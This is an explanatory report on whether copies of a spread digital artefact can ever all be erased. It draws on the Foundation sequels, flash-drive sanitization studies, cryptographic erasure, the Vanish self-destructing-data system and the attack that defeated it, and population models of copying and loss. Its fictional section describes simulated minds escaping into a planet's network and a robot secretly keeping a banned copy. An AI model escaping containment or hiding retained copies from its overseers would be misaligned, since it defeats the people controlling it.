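# Can every copy of a dangerous digital artefact be erased once it has spread?

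## What happens to the banned simulations in the Foundation novels, and what question do they raise?

Erasing a digital artefact means removing every stored form of it so that nobody can use it again. The artefact can be any digital thing that somebody may want gone, such as a file, a dataset, a program, a trained AI model or a stored simulation. The job is manageable while one owner controls every machine that holds a copy. Once other people have taken copies, someone must find them, get each holder to give them up, and have grounds for believing that the search missed none. Hosting companies, courts, security engineers and AI developers all face versions of this problem. Can anyone erase every copy of an artefact after it has spread, and how would they know that they had?

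Isaac Asimov's Foundation novels, and the sequels other writers added after his death, contain several attempts at erasure on a very large scale. The series follows the decline of a Galactic Empire of some twenty-five million worlds, whose capital, Trantor, is a planet-wide city. Its central figure, the mathematician Hari Seldon, invents psychohistory, a method for predicting the behaviour of huge populations, and uses it to plan a successor to the Empire. In 1995 Greg Bear, Gregory Benford and David Brin signed with HarperCollins and the Asimov estate to write three more novels. In a 1996 panel discussion, published as their *Building on Isaac Asimov's Foundation* (1997), Brin said that each writer had to respect what had unambiguously happened in the others' books, including the escape of some ancient simulations into Trantor's computers. He also counted the Empire's "total amnesia" about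 its past among the major questions Asimov had left open.

### Joan of Arc and Voltaire

The banned simulations, or "sims", are programs that imitate Joan of Arc and Voltaire so fully that each believes itself to be the person. Benford first used the pair in a 1989 novella, "The Rose and the Scalpel", which the science fiction database Worlds Without End lists in the anthology *Time Gate*. He brought them into Asimov's universe in *Foundation's Fear* (1997), where they come out of very old storage. In *The Foundation Novels by Isaac Asimov and Friends*, a collection of passages about records and archives, Mattison (1999) quotes Benford's description of data cores in a warren of ancient racks on the planet Sark. According to TV Tropes' volunteer-written page on *Foundation's Fear*, the sims remember a debate from about 8,000 years earlier, so the cores had presumably lain unread for most of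 that time.

Who revived the simulations is less clear, even within one book. In *Foundation's Triumph* (1999), Brin first has Seldon order them revived from a "half-melted archive", in breach of the Empire's Archives Law. Two chapters later, he attributes the revival to conceited experts on Sark. Both may be true, since two groups could read the same cores. This matters to anyone hunting for copies, because each revival can leave its own set.

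An early attempt to destroy the simulations fails. Seldon's colleague Yugo Amaryl brings two data cores to Seldon's office to discuss the simulations, and Dors Venabili, Seldon's wife and secretly a robot, destroys the cores. According to TV Tropes, Amaryl reveals two chapters later that they were worthless substitutes he had brought in case she lost her temper. Dors had not checked what was on them, and destroying something that someone presents as the artefact is poor evidence that the artefact is gone.

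The real sims then get loose in the Mesh, the network that links Trantor's computers and machines. In Brin's words, they "run wild through the planet's data corridors", which throws parts of Trantor into chaos. Seldon ends the trouble by making a deal to get the sims off the planet, along with some other digital beings that had been living in the network. Millions of Joans and as many Voltaires go out into interstellar space, where the winds of exploding stars are meant to blow them clear of the galaxy. Until they left, they threatened Seldon's plan for the Empire's successor, because the plan depends on human affairs staying predictable.

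Forty years after the deal, "a few duplicates" remain. If "a few" means fewer than ten, and "millions" means at least two million, the banishment dealt with more than 99.999 per cent of the copies. That percentage is a poor measure of the result, because each surviving copy of Joan is complete, and whoever holds one could make millions more.

Dors, who once destroyed what she believed were the sims, now has a surviving copy of Joan. In Brin's fourth chapter she takes a piece of dark fabric from her shirt and sends it a coded microwave burst, and Joan's face appears for the first time in months. Dors tells Joan that she is "contraband", and then asks her for advice. She isolates the copy but keeps it, partly out of sympathy and partly because she has had nobody to confide in since leaving Seldon.

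Daneel Olivaw, the robot who has secretly steered humanity for twenty thousand years, also leaks some of what he tries to erase. He has spent much of that time suppressing the historical record. In a passage of *Foundation's Fear* that Mattison reproduces, Dors tells him that she has noticed traces of earlier ages in which people reinvented robots, and he replies, "I could not expunge every scrap of data." Yet by the opening of Brin's novel, Olivaw has himself given Seldon an illegal children's encyclopedia, nearly twenty thousand years old, that contains more of humanity's early history than all the Empire's scholars could assemble.

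Brin's novel also contains the tidiest erasure of the trilogy. Rebels show Seldon a group of ancient spaceships full of data capsules from the human past. Robots take over the yacht he is travelling on and, with his permission, destroy the capsules and the ships. The physical work is simple because everything the destroyers know about is in one place and under their control. Destroying these capsules does not show whether others exist elsewhere.

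### The missing records of Earth

Asimov himself had written about a removal that goes wrong because it is too thorough. In *Foundation's Edge* (1982), set about five centuries after Seldon, the politician Golan Trevize and the historian Janov Pelorat discover that somebody has stripped the Galactic Library on Trantor of all references to Earth, by then a planet of legend. The sequel, *Foundation and Earth* (1986), opens with the reasoning behind this conclusion, in dialogue that Mattison quotes at length. Documents twenty thousand years old do perish, but there ought to be "copies, copies of the copies, and copies of the copies of the copies". War can't explain the loss, because the sack of Trantor left the Library untouched. Known historical records still refer to the Earth documents, so those documents once existed, but they and all quotations from them are gone. Somebody must therefore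 have removed them deliberately and recently.

Trevize then applies the same inference to Gaia, a planet whose inhabitants share a single memory, because its earliest written records are also missing. Bliss, who speaks for the planet, presumes that they were decaying and that people no longer thought them worth keeping. Trevize answers that a living civilisation treasures its earliest records and would never let them go willingly. This argument is weak, because neglect destroys plenty of things that later generations would have treasured. The evidence from Trantor is better because only the records about one planet are missing there, and rot and looting would not be so selective.

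Trevize goes looking because of the gap. He has just made a choice about the future of the galaxy, and he cannot trust it until he knows who hid Earth and why. If he had found a patchy collection of dull, contradictory documents instead, he might well have had no reason to set out.

### Copies, derivatives and dormant copies

In this report, a *copy* is any stored form from which somebody can recover the whole artefact. Compressed, encrypted and split forms count if the key or the parts survive. The half-melted archive was a copy because the sims could still be recovered from it despite the damage. Dors's fabric was also a copy, although it stayed blank until she sent the code and a searcher going through her clothes could have seen only cloth.

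A *derivative* is something that a person or program has made from the artefact and that keeps part of its content, such as a subset, a summary or a model trained on it. Quotations from the lost Earth documents would have been derivatives, and whoever emptied the Library evidently understood that they had to be removed too. Bare citations, which keep almost none of the content, survived and showed that the documents had existed. The sims are themselves distant derivatives of the historical record about two French people. Brin mentions that Seldon first heard of France, Christianity and Plato from them, decades before he owned the encyclopedia, so a law against ancient archives does little good if programs built from their contents can still talk to people.

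The line between a copy and a derivative is not always sharp. Dors's Joan says that her time linked to Voltaire has changed her and taught her some pragmatism. Strictly, she is still a copy of the archived Joan only if somebody could recover the original from her. Otherwise she is a very full derivative. The distinction hardly matters for the ban, since she keeps everything that made the sim worth banning, but it matters a good deal to a searcher who looks only for exact matches.

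A *dormant copy* is one that nobody is serving or using, such as one on an unplugged drive or in a backup. The cores on Sark were dormant for thousands of years, longer than recorded human history, and Dors's Joan is dormant for months at a time. A searcher can't find a dormant copy by looking for signs of use. Dormant copies should still be counted, because a copy that does no harm while dormant can become harmful when someone uses it, as the Sark cores did once somebody read them.

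### Three standards of erasure

People who say that something has been erased may mean different things. The weakest claim is that the artefact is *out of circulation*, meaning that an ordinary searcher can no longer obtain it. A stronger claim is that it is *extinct*, meaning that no copy exists anywhere. The strongest is that it is *irrecoverable*, meaning that no copy exists and nobody can rebuild it. Each claim implies the weaker ones, but not the stronger ones.

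Seldon's deal takes the sims out of circulation, so an ordinary citizen of Trantor can no longer consult Voltaire, but they are far from extinct. Dors has her Joan, a few other duplicates survive, and the banished millions may still exist, since Seldon arranged for them to leave, not to be deleted. Exile puts copies out of reach but reduces their number only if something destroys them on the way.

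That may not have mattered. Seldon wanted to keep the sims from upsetting human affairs while his plan was running, and the weakest standard may have been enough for that. *Foundation's Fear* has a clearer example of matching the standard to the purpose. Emperor Cleon asks Seldon what to do about rebels who commit murder and grand larceny to show their contempt for society, and who become famous when the state executes them. According to TV Tropes' summary, Seldon advises recording them as "Moron One", "Moron Two" and so on, and the scheme is a great success. Their friends and families presumably still know their names, but the rebels wanted fame, so it was enough to keep the names from circulating widely.

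For other purposes, keeping an artefact out of circulation is not enough. If a single holder can do the damage, it makes little difference that the public cannot find the artefact, because safety depends on what that holder does. Joan stays harmless because Dors takes precautions. If Dors lost the fabric or changed her mind, the forty-year-old settlement would no longer protect anyone.

The Earth documents show why extinction can also fall short. Even if no copy survived anywhere, Trevize and Pelorat still find Earth. They follow legends to one of the oldest settled planets, where a historian gives them the coordinates of three worlds that early emigrants from Earth had colonised. In a ruined library on the third, they find a plaque that lists all fifty such worlds with their positions. On the ship's map, the fifty form a rough sphere, and Earth has to lie near its centre. The travellers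 learn the location that the documents would have revealed without recovering a page of them. Extinct information is not irrecoverable if it can be rebuilt from traces in this way, and no amount of deletion in the Galactic Library could have prevented that.

The standards also require different kinds of evidence. Someone can test whether an artefact is out of circulation by trying to get it as an ordinary searcher would. To show that it is extinct, they would have to know about every drive, including those in storage. Whether it is irrecoverable depends partly on what people remember and what they could work out or make again.

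### Where the fiction misleads

Unlike most things that people want to erase, the sims have wills of their own. Publishers Weekly's review of *Foundation's Fear* (1997) describes Benford's simulated minds as taking on "lives of their own". They escape, explore the network, change themselves and negotiate. A photograph or a dataset does none of this, and spreads because people copy it or their software backs it up automatically. Self-copying programs are the main exception among real artefacts, but even they follow instructions that a person wrote.

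An inert file is easier to erase than the simulations in one way, because it cannot notice a search and evade it, so it is hidden only as well as its holder hides it. But it is harder to erase in another way, because it cannot make an agreement. Seldon could get rid of millions of copies through one agreement because the copies could go along with it. Erasing a leaked file this way would require a separate agreement with every person who has it, including those who have forgotten that they do. In this respect Dors is the most realistic element in the story, because she has private and rather sympathetic reasons for keeping something that she agrees is illegal.

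The novels also don't show how often erasure fails. A few duplicates survive in *Foundation's Triumph* because Brin needed a Joan for Dors to talk to, and the records of Earth leave a trail because Asimov was writing a book about the search for Earth. A novel in which the banishment worked perfectly would have been just as easy to write. Readers also learn of the surviving copies from a narrator who knows where everything is. The people running a real campaign have only their own searches, and when a search finds nothing, they can't tell whether every copy is gone or one is still hidden.

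## What does it take to delete a copy that you control?

Suppose the holder of a copy knows which machine it is on, owns that machine, and wants to erase the file completely. The delete command will still usually leave the file's contents where they were, and she probably has more copies than she thinks.

### What the delete command does

A file system keeps an index of the files on a drive. Each entry gives a file's name and where its contents are stored. The delete command removes the entry and marks the space as free, but the contents stay there until the computer writes something else over them. That may take minutes or years, and until then recovery software can often read the contents without the index.

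The owner of a magnetic hard drive can remove a file's data by overwriting the file before deleting it, because new data sent to an address normally land on the same physical spot as the old. In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011) knew of no public demonstration of bulk data recovery from a hard drive overwritten this way. They allowed one exception, which is that overwriting may not reach data left in areas the drive has stopped using because they went bad.

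Solid-state drives, USB sticks and phones use flash memory, which works differently. A flash chip writes data in small units called pages but can erase only a whole block of pages, typically 64 to 256 at a time. Writing can turn a 1 into a 0, but only erasing can turn it back, so changing one page in place would mean erasing every other page in its block. Instead, the drive's controller writes the new version to a fresh page and updates an internal map so that the old address leads there. The old page keeps its contents until the controller erases its block. If an owner overwrites a file with zeros, the zeros go to other pages, and the original pages stay on the chip, where her computer cannot access them.

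The drives in the 2011 study held 6 to 25 per cent more flash than advertised, which left plenty of room for stale copies of files. When the team put 1,000 small files on one drive and took it apart, they found up to 16 stale copies of some files. Their equipment for reading the chips cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost $200.

### Tests on flash drives

To test an erasure method, Wei and colleagues filled a drive with numbered "fingerprints", each 88 bytes long, and applied the method. They then dismantled the drive, read the chips directly and counted the fingerprints that remained.

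The team first tested the erase commands that manufacturers build into drives. Eight of the 12 drives listed the standard command as supported. One of the eight encrypted its contents, so the team could not tell from the chips whether the command had worked. Four others erased everything reliably. Two erased their data only if they had just been reset, but they reported the failures correctly. The last drive reported success but left all its data intact, and a computer could still open its file system.

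Overwriting a whole drive twice was usually enough, but on one drive about a gigabyte, or 1 per cent of the data, survived twenty passes. The team also tested a degausser, a machine that ruins hard drives with a strong magnetic field, on seven flash chips. It left the data on all seven intact because flash chips do not store data magnetically.

The results were worse when the team tried to erase one file and leave the rest of the drive usable. None of the overwriting methods worked every time:

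| Method | Share of the file recovered from solid-state drives | Share recovered from a USB stick |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delete | 4.3–91.3% | 99.4% |
| Gutmann's 35-pass overwrite | 0.8–4.3% | 71.7% |
| US Department of Defense, seven passes | 0.01–4.1% | 0–8.9% |
| Overwriting with pseudorandom data | 6.2–75.7% | 1.1% |
| Mac OS X secure erase | 67.0% | 9.8% |

The ranges come from repeated runs. Most of the methods shared a drive with others, so one method may have overwritten data that another had left behind, and the true amounts left could be larger. Overwriting all the free space on a solid-state drive a hundred times still left 79 to 87 per cent of the deleted data.

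Twelve drives from around 2011 cannot show how often today's drives fail. A false success message is a bug that a manufacturer can fix, but the difficulty of deleting single files comes from the way flash works, so the remedy has to be inside the controller. Wei and colleagues proposed "scrubbing", in which the controller turns every remaining 1 on a stale page into a 0. This caused no errors on chips that store one bit per cell. On chips that store two, scrubbing a page always corrupted one other page, so the controller would have to move that page's data first. Overhead has been another obstacle, and Liu and Aghaei Khouzani (2017) reported a method of secure deletion with 71 per cent less overhead than an erasure-based scheme and 37 per cent less than a cryptographic one.

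How much a leftover fragment matters depends on the artefact. One per cent of a program will probably not run, but one per cent of a list of a million names is still ten thousand names. That fragment is a derivative rather than a copy, though the distinction may not matter to the people named in it.

### Clear, purge and destroy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guideline on wiping storage devices, SP 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). The current revision replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. It has three grades of erasure, which Cyber Compliance Watch, a website about security rules, summarises as follows. *Clearing* a device means overwriting the storage that its user can reach, which protects against casual retrieval. *Purging* it means using a stronger technique, such as erasing the flash blocks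 or destroying an encryption key, that also prevents recovery in a laboratory. *Destroying* it means shredding it, burning it or otherwise making it physically unusable.

The grades fit the 2011 results quite well. Overwriting a flash drive through its normal interface clears it, which may be enough if the drive is going to a colleague, but not if the next owner might take it apart, because stale pages may still be on the chips.

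NIST (2025) also removed most of the practical instructions from the new revision. For everything except destroying encryption keys, it now refers readers to IEEE 2883, a technical standard for wiping storage, to the National Security Agency's specifications, or to a standard approved by their own organisation. The guideline places more emphasis on organisation-wide sanitisation programmes and, according to NIST's bulletin on the revision, covers how to establish trust in a vendor's erase function. This matters because the owner of the drive that falsely reported success would have had no reason to check further.

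### One file in a cloud service

Organisations deliberately keep most of their important files on more than one device. Perlman points out in *File System Design with Assured Delete* that making data easy to recover after a disaster also makes them hard to delete reliably, because recovery depends on having many backups in different places.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a customer uploads one file to a service that keeps three replicas in each of two data centres, making six copies. The service also keeps four weekly and five monthly full backups, and after a few months the file is in all nine. A cache near the file's readers holds another copy to speed up access. An engineer has downloaded the file to a laptop to investigate a fault, and the laptop has its own backup. That makes 18 copies, not counting stale pages on the drives or the original on the customer's computer. The service's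 logs probably hold only the file's name, its size and the times when people opened it, so nobody could rebuild the file from them. But a log that records full requests might well contain the file itself.

Google Cloud (2024) has published a schedule for carrying out a customer's request to delete data:

- It aims to mark the data for deletion within 24 hours. A recovery period of up to 30 days may follow, in case the request was a mistake.
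- Removing the data from active systems generally takes about two months from the request. In some databases, deleted entries stay in large tables until the system rewrites the tables without them, and two months is normally enough for two major rounds of this.
- Backups made before the deletion expire on their own cycle. Google Cloud commits to finishing the whole process within about 180 days.

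A Google Cloud customer who deletes a file on 1 January may still have a recoverable copy in a backup in June. Google Cloud could keep backups for less time, but its customers would then have less protection against faults that go unnoticed for months. Google's general retention policy also allows it to keep some kinds of data for longer "when necessary".

Separately, Google Cloud staff overwrite retired hard drives with zeros, check the result, and crush or shred any drive they cannot erase. In the invented example, a deletion schedule like Google's would eventually erase the replicas and backups. It wouldn't cover the engineer's laptop or the laptop's backup, so somebody would have to remember that they existed.

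### Destroying the key

If every stored copy is encrypted, the owner can make them all unreadable at once, including the ones she has forgotten, by destroying the key. This is called cryptographic erasure. Google Cloud Storage uses it, so data there can become unreadable before the system has overwritten the old blocks or the backups have expired.

Boneh and Lipton (1996) worked out the idea for backup tapes in *A Revocable Backup System*. Many organisations kept a tape of their whole file system every month and stored it indefinitely, sometimes off site. To remove one file from the archive, an operator would have had to load every tape, and might have missed one. In Boneh and Lipton's system, the computer encrypts each chosen file with a random key before writing it to tape. When the user wants the file gone, the computer erases the key. The tapes remain, but nobody, including the file's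 owner, can read that file from them.

Users can also set files to expire. If the system makes a new key for a document each month and keeps only the twelve most recent old keys, drafts become unreadable after about a year.

The difficulty is looking after the keys. The system keeps them in a key file, which also needs a backup, because losing it in a disk crash would make every encrypted backup unreadable. But if the key file went onto tape unprotected, anyone with an old tape could recover a "forgotten" key. Boneh and Lipton therefore encrypt the key file with a master key that changes at every backup and never goes onto tape in readable form. An operator writes the new master key on paper or a floppy disk and destroys the previous one. A deletion becomes permanent only at the next backup, which is within 24 hours if the site backs up daily.

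Back (1996), writing to the Cypherpunks mailing list, quotes Tim May's early objection that keys are data too, so destroying the keys to encrypted files instead of the files themselves "just transfers the problem from one set of data to another". May was right, but the transfer is still useful because a key of a few dozen bytes can stand in for terabytes of backups, and one small secret is much easier to track than every backup tape. However, a small secret is also easy to copy, even by hand on a slip of paper. Perlman, who also proposed encrypting files and destroying the keys, called it difficult to keep keys safe for a set time and then reliably destroy every copy. Her design gives this job to a minimally trusted outside service, which she calls an "ephemerizer".

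Drives that encrypt their own contents raise the same problem inside a single device. One drive in the 2011 study took less than a second to carry out its erase command, because it only had to delete a key. But the team could not check that the key had gone, even by taking the drive apart. Since they had found bugs in ordinary erase commands, they thought it too optimistic to assume that manufacturers had got this one right. They preferred a hybrid method in which the drive deletes the key and then erases the flash blocks, because an inspector can at least check the blocks. (Proving a deletion to an outsider is harder still, and a later section deals with it.)

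Cryptographic erasure also depends on the cipher remaining unbroken. The encrypted file is still on the old tapes, and if someone breaks the cipher in thirty years, the file will be readable again. Boneh and Lipton recognised this risk and recommended longer keys than people normally used in 1996.

### Vanish

You have to trust a person or company to destroy the key, and a court can order them to hand it over first. In *Vanish*, Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues (2009) tried to remove this weakness by ensuring that no single person or company had the key. In their main example, Ann emails her friend Carla about a possible divorce and doesn't want a lawyer to obtain the email from an archive years later.

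Vanish encrypts the message with a random key and splits the key into shares, so that a set number of shares can rebuild the key but any smaller number gives no information about it. It then deletes the local copy of the key and scatters the shares over a distributed hash table, a peer-to-peer network in which each computer stores a small part of one large table. Vanish used the network behind Vuze, a file-sharing program, which had more than a million computers in some 190 countries and discarded entries after eight hours. During those eight hours, Carla's software can collect the shares and read the message. Afterwards, the shares should be gone and every copy of the message should be unreadable.

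Splitting the key made the expiry much more reliable. When the team stored a key in one piece, about 1 per cent of messages expired too early and about 5 per cent lasted well beyond eight hours. When they split the key into 50 shares, with 45 needed to rebuild it, both figures fell below one in a thousand.

Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues (2010), in *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs*, showed that an attacker could afford to record most of the network's contents before they expired, which the design had assumed nobody could do. In a Sybil attack, one attacker joins a network under many false identities. Vuze routinely copied entries to neighbouring computers so that the entries would survive when people switched their machines off, so it also copied them to the attacker. An attacker who kept everything that looked like a share could later look up the right ones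 and decrypt an "expired" message. The researchers recovered the keys to more than 99 per cent of Vanish messages.

The Vanish team had estimated that this kind of attack would cost about $860,000 a year to recover a quarter of the messages. Wolchok and colleagues put the cost at less than $5,000, and at $5,900 for recovering 99 per cent. Part of the difference came from efficient software and part from timing, because the attacker needs to see each entry only briefly during its eight hours. By moving between identities, 544 false participants at a time could do the work of 87,000 permanent ones.

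The remaining mistake was mathematical. If an attacker captures each share with probability *p*, and *k* of the *n* shares are enough to rebuild the key, the chance of reading a message is

P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*.

The probability that an attacker can read a message stays low at first, then climbs steeply as the attacker captures more shares. With the default setting, which requires 7 of a message's 10 shares, an attacker who captures half of all shares can read about 17 per cent of messages, and one who captures 80 per cent can read about 88 per cent. With the safer setting of 45 out of 50, the attacker needs 86 per cent of all shares to read a quarter of the messages, but only 93 per cent to read nine-tenths of them. The Vanish team had approximated this curve with a straight line, which made a nearly complete attack look far more expensive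 than a partial one.

The University of Washington team accepted the finding. They worked with Vuze's developer to limit the copying and make false identities harder to use, and they built a version that split each key between two networks. In a talk, they claimed that these defences had made the attack a hundred times harder. If that means a hundred times more expensive, recovering 99 per cent of messages would have cost about $590,000 a year, still less than their original estimate for recovering a quarter. They then designed a successor, Cascade. Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues describe it in *New Directions for Self-Destructing Data Systems* as an extensible framework that relies on no single trusted party.

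Wolchok and colleagues doubted that any public network like Vuze's could be made safe for Vanish. Vuze's users want entries to survive, but Vanish works only if they disappear, so the two will tend to require conflicting designs. A private network would keep strangers out, but its operator would then be the trusted party that Vanish was meant to avoid. Wolchok and colleagues also worried that people who trusted their data to expire would write more freely and delete less.

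### When destroying the key is enough

Cryptographic erasure works only if the data was encrypted before it spread, so that every copy that left the owner was unreadable without the key. It also requires that nobody has kept the key or a decrypted copy.

A hospital that loses a box of encrypted backup tapes can still make the data unreadable by destroying every copy of the key. If a company emailed an unencrypted spreadsheet to its suppliers last year, encrypting its own copy today does nothing to theirs. Vanish encrypted each message before sending it, but it failed because an attacker could keep enough shares of the key to rebuild it.

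People have to decrypt a file to use it, so it is hard to be sure that nobody kept the decrypted text. Everyone who opens the file has a readable version on a screen, and may save it, print it or use a program that makes temporary copies automatically. Geambasu and colleagues state that Vanish cannot protect Ann if Carla prints the email, and they assume that people with legitimate access trust each other. That is reasonable for two friends and a private message, but much less so for a file that thousands of strangers have opened.

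## Why do some artefacts outlast every effort to remove them while others vanish unaided?

A leaked file may end up on thousands of strangers' machines, and erasing it means deleting it from every one. Even a very good removal method will usually miss at least one copy when it has to work that many times. In the long run, though, the number of copies matters less than whether people make new ones faster than old ones disappear.

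### Removing a fixed number of copies

In the simplest case, nobody makes new copies. If there are *n* copies and each removal independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of removing them all is *p*^*n*. At 99.9 per cent per copy, a campaign has about a 37 per cent chance of removing all of 1,000 copies, and about a 0.005 per cent chance of removing all of 10,000. To have a 99 per cent chance of removing all 10,000, it would need a failure rate of about one in a million per copy.

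In practice, removals are correlated, and this can help. If ten hosting companies hold the 1,000 copies between them, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of deleting everything it holds, the chance of removing every copy rises to 99 per cent, because success depends on ten decisions instead of a thousand.

Differences between holders lower the chance of removing every copy, even when the average success rate stays the same. If 999 copies are certain to be removed and the last belongs to somebody who will never give it up, the average success rate is 99.9 per cent, but the chance of complete removal is zero. If removals are independent, the chance of complete removal for a given average is highest when all the copies are equally easy to remove. A campaign that reports an average compliance rate is therefore likely to look closer to finishing than it is.

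### When copies multiply

People usually go on copying an artefact while others are removing it. A standard biological model for populations that grow and shrink in this way is the linear birth-death process. Each copy produces new ones at a copying rate *c* and disappears at a removal rate *r*. A removal rate of 0.2 a day means the average copy lasts five days, and a copying rate of 0.1 a day means somebody duplicates each copy once every ten days on average.

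Let *q* be the probability that a single copy and everything descended from it eventually disappear. The next thing to happen to the copy is either removal, with probability *r*/(*c* + *r*), or duplication, with probability *c*/(*c* + *r*). After a duplication there are two copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which happens with probability *q*². So

*q* = (*r* + *c**q*²)/(*c* + *r*).

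This equation has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = *r*/*c*. If *r* is at least as large as *c*, extinction is certain. Otherwise the probability of extinction is *r*/*c* starting from one copy and (*r*/*c*)^*n* starting from *n* copies.

Certain extinction may still take a very long time. Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, use the same process to study medieval manuscripts, and their formula gives the chance that one copy's line has ended by day *t*. In the notation used here, it is

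*r*(1 − *m*)/(*r* − *c**m*), where *m* = e^((*c* − *r*)*t*).

Here *m* is the average number of copies on day *t* for each copy at the start. Raising the result to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* lines have ended, which produces these times:

| Copies at the start | Copying rate per day | Removal rate per day | Even chance that all are gone | 99% chance that all are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
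| 1,000 | 0 | 0.2 | day 36 | day 58 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | day 66 | day 108 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | day 135 | day 177 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | about 20 years | about 1,360 years |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | never | never |

When removal is twice as fast as copying, starting with a million copies instead of 1,000 only about doubles the time until all are gone. When the rates are equal, a population that starts at 1,000 copies stays at 1,000 on average, and it dies out only through a long run of chance losses. When copying is twice as fast as removal, the remover's best chance is at the start, while there is only one copy. That copy and its descendants have an even chance of dying out, but with ten copies the chance falls to about 1 in 1,000.

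Nobody knows the exact rates of copying and removal for a real artefact, and both change over time. Copying tends to slow as people lose interest, and removal tends to slow once only the most difficult holders are left. More realistic assumptions would shift the dates in the table a good deal, but the balance between copying and removal would still matter.

### One copy out of reach

Consider the 1,000 copies with a 99 per cent chance of being gone by day 108, and add one dormant copy on an unplugged drive. No removal reaches it, so its removal rate is zero. The copies online still die out on schedule, but the artefact cannot go extinct for as long as the drive remains readable. (How a campaign might find the drive is a matter for the next section.)

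The dormant copy's effect depends on how fast the campaign is removing copies when the owner plugs in the drive and posts the file. If she posts it on day 200 while the campaign is still removing copies at the old rate, her upload will start a line of copies that dies out after producing, on average, one more copy. But campaigns run out of money and attention. If the removal rate has dropped to 0.05 a day while the copying rate is still 0.1, her upload has an even chance of starting a line that never dies out.

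A campaign that can't reach dormant copies has to stay ready for as long as any of them might still work. Some will disappear without its help, because drives fail and people throw them away. But somebody who values the file will move it to a new drive before the old one fails.

### Medieval manuscripts

Medieval literature offers a test of the model over centuries of copying and loss. Before printing, a text lasted only if scribes kept copying it while fire, wear and neglect destroyed the existing manuscripts. A text can be treated as the artefact and its manuscripts as the copies, although they were less exact than digital copies because scribes changed what they copied.

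Camps and his co-authors simulated 500 years of copying and loss for manuscripts of French tales of knights, such as those about Charlemagne and King Arthur. Scribes copied manuscripts for the first 250 years, after which manuscripts could only be lost. The simulations matched the surviving evidence best when the average manuscript was copied about twice and half of all manuscripts disappeared every 40 to 60 years. At those rates, 40 to 50 per cent of the works survive, but only about 1 per cent of the manuscripts. Popular Science's *60% of medieval knight tales lost to time*, which covers the version published in *PNAS Nexus*, reports that over 95 per cent of the manuscripts were lost.

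According to the formula, most works that disappear do so early, while they have few copies, and those that get past that stage can survive enormous losses. With rates from the middle of the best-fitting ranges, about 44 per cent of works die out while scribes are still copying. The works that remain at the end of that period have about 200 manuscripts each on average. Over the next 250 years, nearly 98 per cent of all manuscripts are destroyed and none are replaced, but only another 10 per cent or so of the original works are lost.

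In *Forgotten Books* (2022), Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without assuming any rates of copying or loss. They counted 3,648 surviving documents containing 799 works of heroic and chivalric fiction in six languages, then applied a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many works survive in only one document, others have probably been lost entirely. They found 326 works that survive in one document and 143 that survive in two. Squaring the first figure and dividing by twice the second gives an estimate of about 372 lost works.

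That makes about 1,170 original works, of which 68 per cent survive. A related calculation suggests there were once about 40,600 documents, of which 9 per cent survive. So although roughly nine in ten documents were lost, only about a third of the works disappeared. Both survival rates are upper limits, because the method gives the smallest number of missing works and documents that fits the evidence.

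Kestemont and his co-authors estimate that 81 per cent of Irish works survive, compared with 54 per cent of French and 39 per cent of English ones. French literature was large, but its size did not protect the many works that existed in only a few documents and were therefore easy to lose. Irish and Icelandic documents were spread more evenly across works.

Some historians doubt that such models can measure loss at all. In *Comment on "How Science Survived"* (2005), Declercq criticised an earlier population model which estimated that about two in seven ninth-century copies of a textbook by the monk Bede had survived. That rate implied just under 300 copies at the time, but Declercq counted 880 cathedral and monastery libraries in the Carolingian empire alone, many of which had several copies of the book. He also argued that a constant rate of loss makes no sense for manuscripts. More than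 6,000 medieval books from some 500 British libraries are still identifiable, but nearly half come from 14 of those libraries.

Declercq's objection about constant rates also applies to the newer simulations. Camps and his co-authors acknowledge that a few real works survive in far more manuscripts than their model produces, presumably because those texts were much more popular or happened to end up in safer places. Such differences are a good reason to distrust any exact forecast from a birth-death model, but they make extinction less likely for popular works. An artefact with a few devoted keepers will outlast one whose copies all face average risks.

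At the average speed that Camps and his co-authors found, a medieval scribe needed about 72 days to copy a 200-leaf volume, so a sudden burst of interest could not produce thousands of manuscripts overnight. Digital copying has no such limit, so the copying rate can rise faster than any removal campaign can respond.

### When suppression prompts copying

An attempt to remove something can raise the copying rate. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued over an aerial photograph of her house, one of thousands in an online archive of the Californian coast. Hardly anyone had looked at the picture before the lawsuit, but hundreds of thousands of people visited the site in the month after the case became news. People now call this kind of backfire the Streisand effect.

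In 2007, people copied a key to the AACS encryption system in protest against attempts to remove it. AACS protected films on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, and the key was a number that takes 32 characters to write down. After somebody published it, the body that licensed AACS demanded its removal. Digg, a site where users voted for links, complied by deleting posts that contained the key. On 1 May its users responded by flooding the site with the key, and Digg's founder announced that the site would stop deleting such posts. Within days the key was on hundreds of thousands of web pages and on T-shirts.

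The licensing body could at least put a different key on later discs, which made the old number useless for those, but hackers soon published the new key as well. Few artefacts are as easy to spread as the number, which anyone could retype in a few seconds or fit into a joke or a song. Someone who wanted to protest in the same way with a dataset of several terabytes would need to buy drives to store it.

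Such a reaction can make a large difference in the birth-death model. In the favourable case from the table, people copy at 0.1 a day and the campaign removes copies at 0.2, so extinction is certain. If publicity permanently raises the copying rate to 0.3, ten copies have less than a 2 per cent chance of dying out, and 1,000 have practically none.

A brief reaction delays erasure less. If the copying rate rises to 0.5 for one week and then falls back, 1,000 copies grow to about 8,200, and the date at which there is an even chance that they are all gone moves from day 66 to about day 94. This four-week delay is a smaller problem than the dormant copies the reaction can leave behind. People make about 12,000 new copies during that week, and if one in 1,000 ends up on a drive that its owner puts away, the campaign has created a dozen dormant copies that it cannot reach.

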